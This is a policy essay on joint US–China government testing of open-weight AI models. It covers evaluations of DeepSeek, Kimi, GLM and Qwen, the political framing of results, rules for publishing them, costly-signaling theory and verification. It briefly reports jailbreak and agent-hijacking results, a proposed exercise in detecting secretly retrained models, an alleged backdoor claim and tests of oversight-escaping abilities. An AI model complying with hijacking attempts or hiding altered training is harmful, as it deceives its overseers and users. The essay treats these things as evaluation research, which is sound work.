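Testing a model before its release depends partly on permission. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release, with the company's agreement, so allied governments know how to do such work together. Testing Qwen or gpt-oss gives governments no practice in negotiating that kind of access with a rival, or in protecting the secrets that inspectors would see, because anyone can already download the files.

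Governments could compare test scores on public models for years without getting better at detecting hidden training. Testers need a model to test, and a government that was breaking an agreement wouldn't disclose the one it was training. Inspectors would have to look for chips, electricity use and data centers. Seismologists can detect an underground nuclear explosion from another continent, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellites can spot a large data center but can't show what its computers are doing.

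Inspectors also need to know whether the model they see is the one its owner uses. With an open-weight model, the teams can check by comparing file hashes. In a Network report, Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large but describe both of their models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, whereas Mistral's open-weight Large releases of that period had 123 billion. Publishing the hashes would have settled which files Singapore ran. Hashes would help much less with a secret model on its owner's computers, because the owner could show inspectors one set of files and give its army or its customers another.

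In a joint exercise, two teams could begin to practice this last skill on a public model, though nobody is publicly known to have tried it. One team would run either the original model or a copy it had secretly retrained. The other would question the model and try to work out from the answers which version it was. The teams would then swap roles. They would learn how much retraining a careful tester can miss. Unlike a comparison of mathematics scores, the exercise would require each side to try to fool the other.

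## How governments use test results on each other's models

Governments can draw opposite conclusions from a joint test even when their testing teams agree on every score. Critics of joint testing expect officials on both sides to pick the numbers that suit them. No official joint US–Chinese result exists, but American and Chinese institutions already test each other's models separately, and CAISI has tested a Chinese model with UK AISI. These institutions' and their governments' statements about those tests are the best available evidence of how they would treat a joint result.

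### The DeepSeek report of 2025

At the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost every measure, according to GovConExec. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents running on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to be hijacked into following malicious instructions. In jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

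CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, what they cost to run and how quickly people were adopting them. Prices and download counts add little to a safety report and matter more to a government watching a commercial rival.

Officials immediately used the report politically. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, warned that security flaws and censorship might endanger national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). The tests could show that DeepSeek's models were weaker and easier to misuse, but not that foreign AI is dangerous in general, since that claim would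 cover even a foreign model that beat GPT-5 on all 19 benchmarks.

Before anyone knew the scores, Trump's AI Action Plan had called for an evaluation of this kind, and members of the U.S. Senate had written to Lutnick on August 1 about allegations that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. This may explain why Lutnick had a conclusion ready, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. The report was also useful to CAISI. Senator Ted Budd cited it in a June 2026 letter supporting the center, whose research, he wrote, "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" (Budd, 2026).

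Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) criticized CAISI's choice of models, pointing out that it had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. Any careful test risks being out of date when it appears, but a government working alone can also choose when to stop adding models, while two teams testing jointly would have to agree on a cut-off date.

### Later reports on Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM

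CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was shorter and drier. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On one of the two mathematics tests, it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. That result is in the table but not in the key findings, which do mention that in its first month the model had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1.

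In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task, and the chance rises with the model's ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results and put them on a scale where each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

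V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro roughly matching American models that were only two months old.

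The two estimates rest on different tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to a set before seeing the results, which is a good reason to trust its estimate more. But much of the gap appeared on tests that outsiders can't fully inspect. On PUMaC, a public mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen, they scored 46% and 79%.

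Developers can't train a model on private questions, deliberately or by accident, but DeepSeek also can't check whether a hidden fault in the test lowered its score, as the software around Llama lowered that model's score in the 2024 pilot. The private tests were probably right that V4 Pro was behind, since it also trailed badly on a public set of hacking puzzles, though CAISI estimated that score from a sample. The size of the gap is less certain. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and its published table has three mathematics tests but only one abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2. That test therefore seems to have counted as much as all the mathematics, where V4 Pro was nearly level. Different weights would probably have changed the estimated gap in months.

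CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, although officials had reportedly told the center in June to pause such publications. The assessment was more favorable to a Chinese developer than the earlier DeepSeek report. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 performed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI again used a private benchmark to dispute the developer's claim, finding that GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

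CAISI took several steps to make its test fair, all of which a Chinese team would probably have requested. It downloaded the weights, ran the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

It might have objected to the treatment of safeguards. When CAISI measured ability, it switched off the outer filters on the leading closed American models to see the most they could do. When it measured resistance to misuse, it tested closed American models with the filters on, as the public gets them. Each choice makes sense on its own, but together they let American companies score well on ability with one setup and on safety with another. GLM-5.2 had only its built-in refusals in both cases, because CAISI ran the downloaded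 weights and didn't test Z.ai's online service. CAISI could reply that a criminal would also run the weights. A joint report could include results for both the online service and the weights.

### The British–American test of Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the UK and US government AI institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The report on their joint test names no Chinese evaluator.

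One of the two tests they used, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how close it comes to turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the best American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

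The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

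The institutes called their work preliminary. They said they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI's model was hosted, and based their estimate of overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot had promised the weights by July 27, four days after publication, so the testers presumably used the model through an online service. If so, they could not have compared file hashes with anyone else.

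The institutes also published only combined figures, under a joint name. In the Llama pilot, readers could see where the teams' scores differed and why. Readers of the Kimi K3 assessment can't tell which institute ran which tests or whether the two ever disagreed. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, but the joint figure about two weeks later was 24%. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The institutes may have changed a setting, but the assessment gives no reason. The difference is harmless here because the American models were so far ahead.

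The official presentation was more restrained than in 2025. The page for Kimi K3 includes no statement from Lutnick, and neither do the pages for Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Still, the order of the findings favors an American reading. The phrase "significantly below" appears four times, including three times in the opening summary, while the successful attack is reported only near the end. A cautious defender would have wanted that finding near the top. The summary does warn that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, and the institutes disclose that they switched off the American models' outer safeguards.

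Reassuring scores can be awkward for officials too. Shen wrote that the findings challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. If Kimi K3 was far behind, the case for urgent restrictions was weaker. Yet Xiao recounts that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after its release, during a debate in Washington over whether they had copied American models. A low score on hacking is not evidence for or against copying. In August the White House told American companies that its new voluntary testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report. Under the framework, companies offer advanced models to the government for review, which would be hard to arrange with Chinese developers. CAISI can still download and test their models, but a joint test of Qwen would not feed into any American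 review process, so officials could give the result as much or as little weight as they liked.

### Why one gap is eight months and another four

UK AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones seems quite different from CAISI's eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models four months older, and V4 Pro performed like one that was five months older.

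The difference comes mostly from what each institute measured.

| Model | Test | Tester | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks the developer reported | DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | UK AISI | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | CAISI | About 8 months |
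| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests combined | CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | UK AISI | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Several subjects combined | CAISI | About 6 months |

UK AISI and CAISI measured similar things when they tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and both found it comparable to Opus 4.6's. This is some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI shades its results to make China look weak. But the institutes emphasized different points, either of which an official could quote accurately. UK AISI wanted to know how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities, so it stressed that this gap was short and shrinking. CAISI was comparing American and Chinese developers, so it stressed that China was behind.

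Measuring the gap in months also obscures how much the models differ in ability. When the best models improve slowly, a small difference in ability can amount to many months, and after a sudden jump a huge difference may amount to only a few. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made such a jump in April 2026. GLM-5.2 came out about two months later and scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 is also described as four months behind, but that figure compares it with a different model. UK AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

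Cost comparisons are no more stable. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its conditions on price and ability, and found V4 Pro from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro, which cost 28 cents.

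Test results on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, could support three different claims. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company reported a score of 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a Chinese company could advertise that lead. On ExploitBench, where the model has to build an attack, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%, a gap an American official could cite. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) led with the finding that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since its predecessor, an increase a security agency could warn about.

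### What Chinese testers publish

Chinese institutions have handled results differently, and their best-documented tests are of Chinese models. Of the 15 coding models that CAICT tested in July 2025, nine were versions of Qwen, four were from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two were from DeepSeek. CAICT rated only four below medium risk. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in his newsletter ChinAI (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026) that CAICT made most of its reported results anonymous. In another test, CAICT said that harmful output from an unnamed "domestic reasoning large model" had risen by 200% under attack.

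Keeping models anonymous probably helps CAICT get companies to take part. In its 2026 program, developers register for tests, and CAICT issues certificates and then publicizes results. But without a model's name, customers can't avoid a high-risk model and foreign evaluators can't rerun the test. CAISI, by contrast, names Chinese models and publishes their failures. A joint test of a single public model couldn't be anonymous, so CAICT would have to accept more exposure for a Chinese company than it usually allows.

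The two countries can also find opposite faults in the same family of models. CAISI has called an updated version of DeepSeek R1 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, because its answers so often matched Communist Party positions. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested R1, found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. If DeepSeek trained its next model to avoid such topics more strictly, the model might do better in CAICT's test and worse in CAISI's.

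Shanghai AI Lab is more open and names the American models it tests. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered 18 models, half of them American: four versions of Llama, two of Claude, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sorted results into green, yellow and red zones, where red means that development or use should stop. No model reached red. Most reached yellow for persuasion and manipulation, none did for cyberattacks, and the lab couldn't rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks.

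In an update the following February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The models solved easy and moderate hacking exercises but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from mistakes. Both reports summarize their findings by type of risk rather than by country and call for collective action. The 2025 tests used Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, which CAISI also uses, so an American and a Chinese team could probably start with the same tools.

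The clearest Chinese counterpart to Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek report is the national vulnerability database's claim that Claude contains a backdoor, which led to Alibaba's internal ban. Xiao gives no technical details and attributes the word "backdoor" to the database. She describes the episode and American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment as part of a "worrying" pattern of reciprocal actions. If the alleged flaw was in the model itself, outsiders would struggle to confirm or refute it because Claude's weights are secret.

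### Rules for publishing a joint result

Xiao asks both governments to tone down narratives that treat every AI development as part of their rivalry. Lutnick would probably have ignored such a request in 2025. The two testing teams can agree on rules for their own report, but they can't control what a cabinet secretary posts online. At most, they can make a distorted account easy to expose.

One option is to give both governments a veto over a single joint text. Neither could then misstate the other's position, and readers would know that both had accepted every sentence. But each could also delete whatever embarrassed it. If the Kimi K3 test had been a joint US–Chinese one, Beijing might have deleted the finding that the safeguards never intervened, and Washington might have objected to any comparison with American models whose filters were on. The final text might have said little more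 than that the exchange was productive. Evaluators who expected a veto would also soften their drafts in advance, and a government that lost an argument could leak the figure it preferred without the context.

A veto would do less damage if it covered only passages that would help an attacker and everything else had to be released on a fixed date. The governments would still argue about which passages those are, so they might want a third laboratory, perhaps Singapore's, to decide.

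Under another arrangement, the teams would publish one agreed table of results, and each government would add an annex with its own interpretation. This would preserve disagreements that a veto would remove. But each government would promote its own annex, and most people would never read the other. Using the Kimi K3 figures, an American annex could truthfully say that the model had failed to gain full control in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, and a Chinese annex could truthfully say that the American models were tested with their safety filters off. Each annex would gain credibility from appearing in a joint report, even though the other side had not endorsed it.

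The teams would therefore need to take the most care over the agreed table. Before the test, they could agree on the comparison models, the safeguard settings and the weight of each subject, and promise to report every result. CAISI already commits to its benchmarks in advance, so it would only have to extend that practice. For private benchmarks, each team could contribute some questions, exchange hashes of them before the test, and reveal the questions to the other team afterward. Each team would have to write new questions for the next model, since a developer might have trained on the old ones.

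Releasing the raw logs would give outsiders the strongest check on the results. They could find out, for example, why GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24%, or whether a grader had marked good answers wrong. But logs from ExploitBench could contain attack code for a browser engine that billions of people use, and releasing logs from PortBench would ruin it as a private test. The logs from either test would also reveal each team's elicitation methods. Because one attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens, few people would read the full record, and an official could quote a single alarming exchange as if it were typical.

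Most of these drawbacks disappear if the teams test harmless abilities with published questions, as they probably would at first. They could then release everything, and reporters could look up any line a minister quoted. For hacking or biology, the public would get the table and the annexes, while the teams exchanged as much of the logs as their governments allowed. They could also leave a sealed copy with a third laboratory in case of a dispute. In either case, both teams should publish at the same time, because whoever announces first can shape how the press reports the results.

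## What taking part costs a government, and what it reveals

A government that promises, before it knows the scores, to publish every result risks embarrassing its own companies, and the other side could learn something from its willingness to take that risk. The other side would learn much less if both agreed to run grade-school mathematics problems on an old copy of Llama, because almost any government would agree to that. Organizers can make participation more informative by adding risk, but then some well-meaning governments will stay away.

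### What each part of a test would give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable AI in general, including its dangerous abilities, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could also expose secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

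They judged evaluation and shared infrastructure harder to cooperate on than common protocols or research into verification, though they didn't advise against either. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, and a verification method can often confirm a claim without revealing much else, but evaluators look for something new. Siddiqui also helped write the list of promising topics that gave priority to official talks on evaluating dangerous capabilities. The two positions are compatible because officials can discuss what to test for without sharing their techniques.

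This ranking covers evaluation in general, including tests of closed models. Testing a public model avoids some of the risks, and the rest vary a lot between parts of the test.

The weights are the easiest part, because both sides already have them. The teams should still open the files on isolated machines, since files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened.

Published test questions reveal little beyond which risks worry a government. Private questions lose much of their value once a rival's developers can train on them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that anyone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability could also use a test for that ability to track their progress. Researchers have built early versions of systems that run a test without revealing its questions, which might eventually reduce this problem.

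Elicitation methods are more sensitive. Evaluators found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. If American testers showed their Chinese counterparts a better way to get hacking skills out of Qwen, Alibaba might use it to improve the next version. The teams could avoid this by using only published techniques, or by testing something less sensitive, such as how often a model gives false or biased answers.

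Sharing logs carries all these risks and could also reveal how advanced a country's AI is. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warned of "unintended capabilities disclosure", where experts reveal how advanced their country is although their government wants to keep that secret. Some might do it deliberately to build trust, and others might find it hard to discuss their work without doing so. A full log could show how fast the model ran, and a specialist might use that to estimate what chips the testers had. A Chinese laboratory that used chips covered by American export controls would not want to share that. The teams could delete the timing and hardware details before exchanging logs, but two scores sometimes disagree because of a difference in hardware or software, which would be harder to identify without those details.

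Infrastructure is mostly a problem with closed models, where outside testers may need special access to the developer's systems. With a public model, each team can use its own computers, though shared testing software could still contain a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code for verification tools and paying outsiders to find flaws, and the same precautions would suit a joint test.

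The safest exercise would therefore use published questions and prompts, and remove technical details from the logs. Guest and Williams would allow somewhat more, since their list of lower-risk topics includes technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system escape human oversight. Neither government has an obvious reason to want such abilities in its own models.

### Why a free test proves little

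A costly signal is informative only if the burden of sending it deters insincere governments more than sincere ones. Suppose a sincere government would act on a test's findings and keep a later agreement, while an insincere one only wants credit for cooperating. The figures in the following example are all invented.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that the Chinese side is sincere. Suppose also that sincere partners always join a test that requires no sacrifice, and insincere ones join 90% of the time. Out of 100 such partners, all 30 sincere ones and 63 of the 70 insincere ones would join. If China joins, the official should raise the estimate only to 30 out of 93, or about 32%. The same calculation applies to a Chinese official judging Washington.

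Now suppose that joining means publishing bad results about one's own companies, and that 80% of sincere partners and 30% of insincere ones still join. Then 24 of the 30 sincere partners and 21 of the 70 insincere ones join. The chance that a partner who joins is sincere rises to 24 out of 45, or about 53%.

| Invented case | Sincere partners who join | Insincere partners who join | Sincere share of those who join | Sincere share of those who refuse |
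|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free test | 30 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 32% | 0% |
| Bad results published | 24 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 53% | 11% |
| Price that deters both equally | 15 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 30% | 30% |

In the last case, half of each group joins, perhaps because the computers are expensive, so the official learns nothing. Even a heavy burden isn't informative if it falls equally on everyone. Publishing bad results is also a less reliable signal than the example suggests. A government quarreling with one of its companies might be glad to embarrass it. Anyone can already test an open model and publish its failures, so official confirmation may add little to the damage. The damage may also differ between the two countries, since Chinese officials have more control over how their press would report a bad score.

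In the free test, only insincere partners refuse, so a refusal would be much more revealing than an acceptance. But real governments also refuse for other reasons, such as a tariff dispute or a lack of staff.

If each decision to join were independent, nine or ten tests that require no sacrifice from a government would tell the official about as much as the single test that does. But a government that gave up little to join the first test would probably give up little to join the next nine, so the repeated tests would tell the official less than that.

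*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to send a costly signal. The leader can sink costs by paying in advance, as when a country mobilizes its troops, or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters and other audiences at home will punish them for breaking. In a joint test, paying for a laboratory would be a sunk cost, and a public promise to release all the results by a certain date would tie the government's hands.

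A small cost may not make a signal more believable. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested four kinds of cost in experiments. For three of them, people found a low-cost signal no more believable than a free one, though a high-cost signal was more credible. Politicians seem to respond to costly signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved the members thought a foreign leader was. But a country that seems resolved to carry out a threat won't necessarily keep an agreement.

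Reassurance theory fits the problem of joint testing more closely. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can use costly signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In Kydd's model, two states interact in two rounds, usually with more at stake in the second. Benign states prefer cooperating to exploiting a partner who cooperates, and hostile states prefer the reverse. If little is at stake in the first round, a hostile state gives up little by cooperating and can then exploit its partner in the second. If too much is at stake in the first round, even benign states won't take the risk.

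Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. The payoffs show why the size of the first-round stakes matters. A hostile player who exploits a partner in the second round gets $1, compared with 33 cents if neither cooperates. If one player in three is benign, and benign players trust anyone who cooperates in the first round, then pretending to be benign in that round gives a hostile player a one-in-three chance of an extra 67 cents, worth about 22 cents on average. When both rounds have the same stakes, pretending costs 33 cents and isn't worth it. When the first-round stakes are a fifth as large, it costs less than 7 cents and is worth it. Pretending stops being worthwhile when the first-round stakes reach about two-thirds of those in the second, while a benign player should be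 willing to cooperate until they reach twice those in the second.

The stakes in testing a public model are a tiny fraction of those in an agreement to limit advanced AI, so in Kydd's model an insincere government would gladly join the test. The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But distrust did more harm than it does in Kydd's model, where two benign states can always find suitable stakes however suspicious they are. When players knew that only a third of them were benign, two benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are an imperfect guide to governments, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a well-designed test would quickly overcome the distrust between Washington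 and Beijing.

### What a first step can do without proving intent

Supporters can accept all this and still argue that a first test doesn't have to prove anything about intentions. It can give American and Chinese teams the kind of practice that the International Network's institutes got in 2024 and 2025, and such skills take time to acquire. Sheehan distinguishes between understanding a risk and intending to act on it, and a test can reveal a good deal about a government's understanding even when it reveals nothing about its intentions.

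Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues for starting early because he expects that once officials are negotiating, opponents of an agreement will seize on every technical doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. He wants American and Chinese specialists to establish shared findings before positions harden, possibly through parallel or unofficial exercises at first. Daley is mainly concerned with testing monitoring systems, not models, but his argument also applies to models, because two teams can decide more honestly how much elicitation is enough while no company's product depends on the answer.

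This reply answers the charge that a test is worthless if taking part requires no sacrifice. But supporters who justify the test by the skills it builds can't then present Beijing's or Washington's participation as a sign of goodwill. An insincere government could also use what it learned to make a bad model look safe.

A first test that requires no sacrifice becomes more useful if more demanding ones follow. In a 1962 book, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a country should reduce tension by taking conciliatory steps on its own and enlarging them as its rival responded. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* explains that the steps had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something had changed. Osgood's rules, quoted in the magazine *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987), also required the country to announce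 each step beforehand and openly invite a response. The steps should continue for a considerable time even without an immediate response.

Washington could follow these rules without negotiating a joint plan. CAISI could test gpt-oss as hard as it tests Chinese models, publish the failures and invite China to do the same for Qwen. If a Chinese institute accepted, CAISI could then offer logs for part of the test. If none did, CAISI could stop there, with little lost beyond some embarrassment for OpenAI. An American company might reasonably complain that its government had singled it out, but CAISI could answer that it already publishes the failures of Chinese companies' models.

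President Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests is the usual example of Osgood's method. The Soviet Union reciprocated, though it is uncertain how much Osgood influenced Kennedy. The Belfer Center writes that Kennedy knew the book, but Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of the strategy until many years later. Bidgood, an arms control specialist who favors the approach, notes the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that the stakes and the temptation to cheat grow with each exchange, so a rival that behaved well in the early rounds may not do so later. A Chinese or American institute that released honest results on a public model such as Qwen might still conceal a test of a military model.

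### When the evidence is next to a secret

Willingness to join a harmless test is a poor guide to how a government would treat inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to deter secret cheating. But if the monitoring reveals too much else, the inspecting side may gain more by using what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both conditions. If, to use invented figures, inspectors need a 70% chance of catching a violation but the other country can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance, the two sides can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

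Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. A government's refusal to admit inspectors can therefore be as misleading as a promise that requires no sacrifice.

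The two conditions are easier to meet when a country can check its rival without the rival's help. Coe and Vaynman argue that the great powers were able to limit battleships between the world wars because spies could count them, whereas limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. A country can likewise test its rival's public models without permission, and the tests reveal nothing about army bases or unreleased models, so there is little trade-off between transparency and security.

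Letting inspectors find out what a large data center is doing would risk exposing other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's model is a reason to look at which other secrets are kept in the same place. Daley points out that the same chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and that even bare records of computer use could reveal how fast a country could start a large project. Better analysis would help inspectors catch cheating, but also learn things the agreement was not meant to disclose. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side see what inspectors collected and kept. It is unknown whether anyone can build such a system for advanced AI.

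Two teams could practice this separation with a public model. The host would run a test on its own computers and show the visitors only enough to confirm the model used and the score. The visitors would then list everything else they had inferred, such as the number of chips or the type of software. Both teams would compare that list with the truth to learn how much the procedure leaks. The host could use ordinary civilian computers with nothing important on them, so a leak would do no damage.

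American and Chinese engineers could test a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can run a model and sign a hash of the files it used. An inspector can then compare that hash with the hash of the approved model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but says today's hardware may not be secure enough for use between governments. Each side's engineers could attack the other's setup and report which attacks worked. This would be verification research, which Bucknall and colleagues consider easier to share than evaluation, although the engineers would still have to keep their best attacks out of the report.

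### Making participation more informative

Organizers could learn more about governments' intentions from a test by adding terms that a sincere government would mind less than an insincere one. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that costly signals in technology policy create tensions between transparency, privacy and security. The best terms would therefore put a government's reputation at risk without exposing its secrets.

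Registering the tests in advance, which the institutes discussed in the Llama pilot, is one such term. But because the models are public, a government can download one, run the whole test in private and join only if it likes the result. The two sides could prevent this by choosing models that don't exist yet, such as the first open-weight model that Alibaba and OpenAI each release after a certain date. Each government would then commit before it knew how its own company's model would perform. The teams should also name a substitute at the start, in case either company releases nothing for a year.

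Equal scrutiny of both countries' models would matter just as much. Washington would give up nothing by joining a program that tested only Qwen, so its participation would prove nothing to Beijing. The teams should test one model from each country with the same questions and effort. Each government should publish the results for its own country's model under its own name. The two countries also need equal roles in the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* examined 29 instances of an institute taking part in the International Network's exercises, and recorded who had authority over the design and who ran the models. Organizers could check their own plan in the same way. The best American models would still be exempt, so Washington could offer more in a later round by arranging for Chinese testers to question a closed model through an ordinary customer connection. This would reveal no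 weights but might produce awkward headlines.

Each team could also test the other's honesty with little work by rerunning a random sample of its results. If a team had falsified 5% of 1,000 recorded answers, the other would have more than a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry by rerunning 50. A mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, because models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the teams would have to repeat suspicious cases several times. A government that expected to cheat would probably resist this term, while one that only wanted to protect its methods could accept it for published questions.

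A government's follow-up may reveal more than the test itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends recording commitments, findings, repairs, remaining risks and a review date. In a US–China program, each government could promise to report by a fixed date what it had asked the developer to fix and whether the developer had fixed it. CAISI, for example, could publicly ask OpenAI to repair gpt-oss and then test the next version. A government interested only in the announcement would be reluctant to do this work, especially after the summit.

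*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also suggests moving gradually from joint evaluations to mutual recognition of results. That would make joining a weaker signal of concern for safety, because Beijing would have a commercial reason to take part even if it didn't care about safety. A promise of more chips would have the same effect. In terms of the worked example, rewards raise the share of insincere partners who join, so organizers should leave rewards out of the early rounds.

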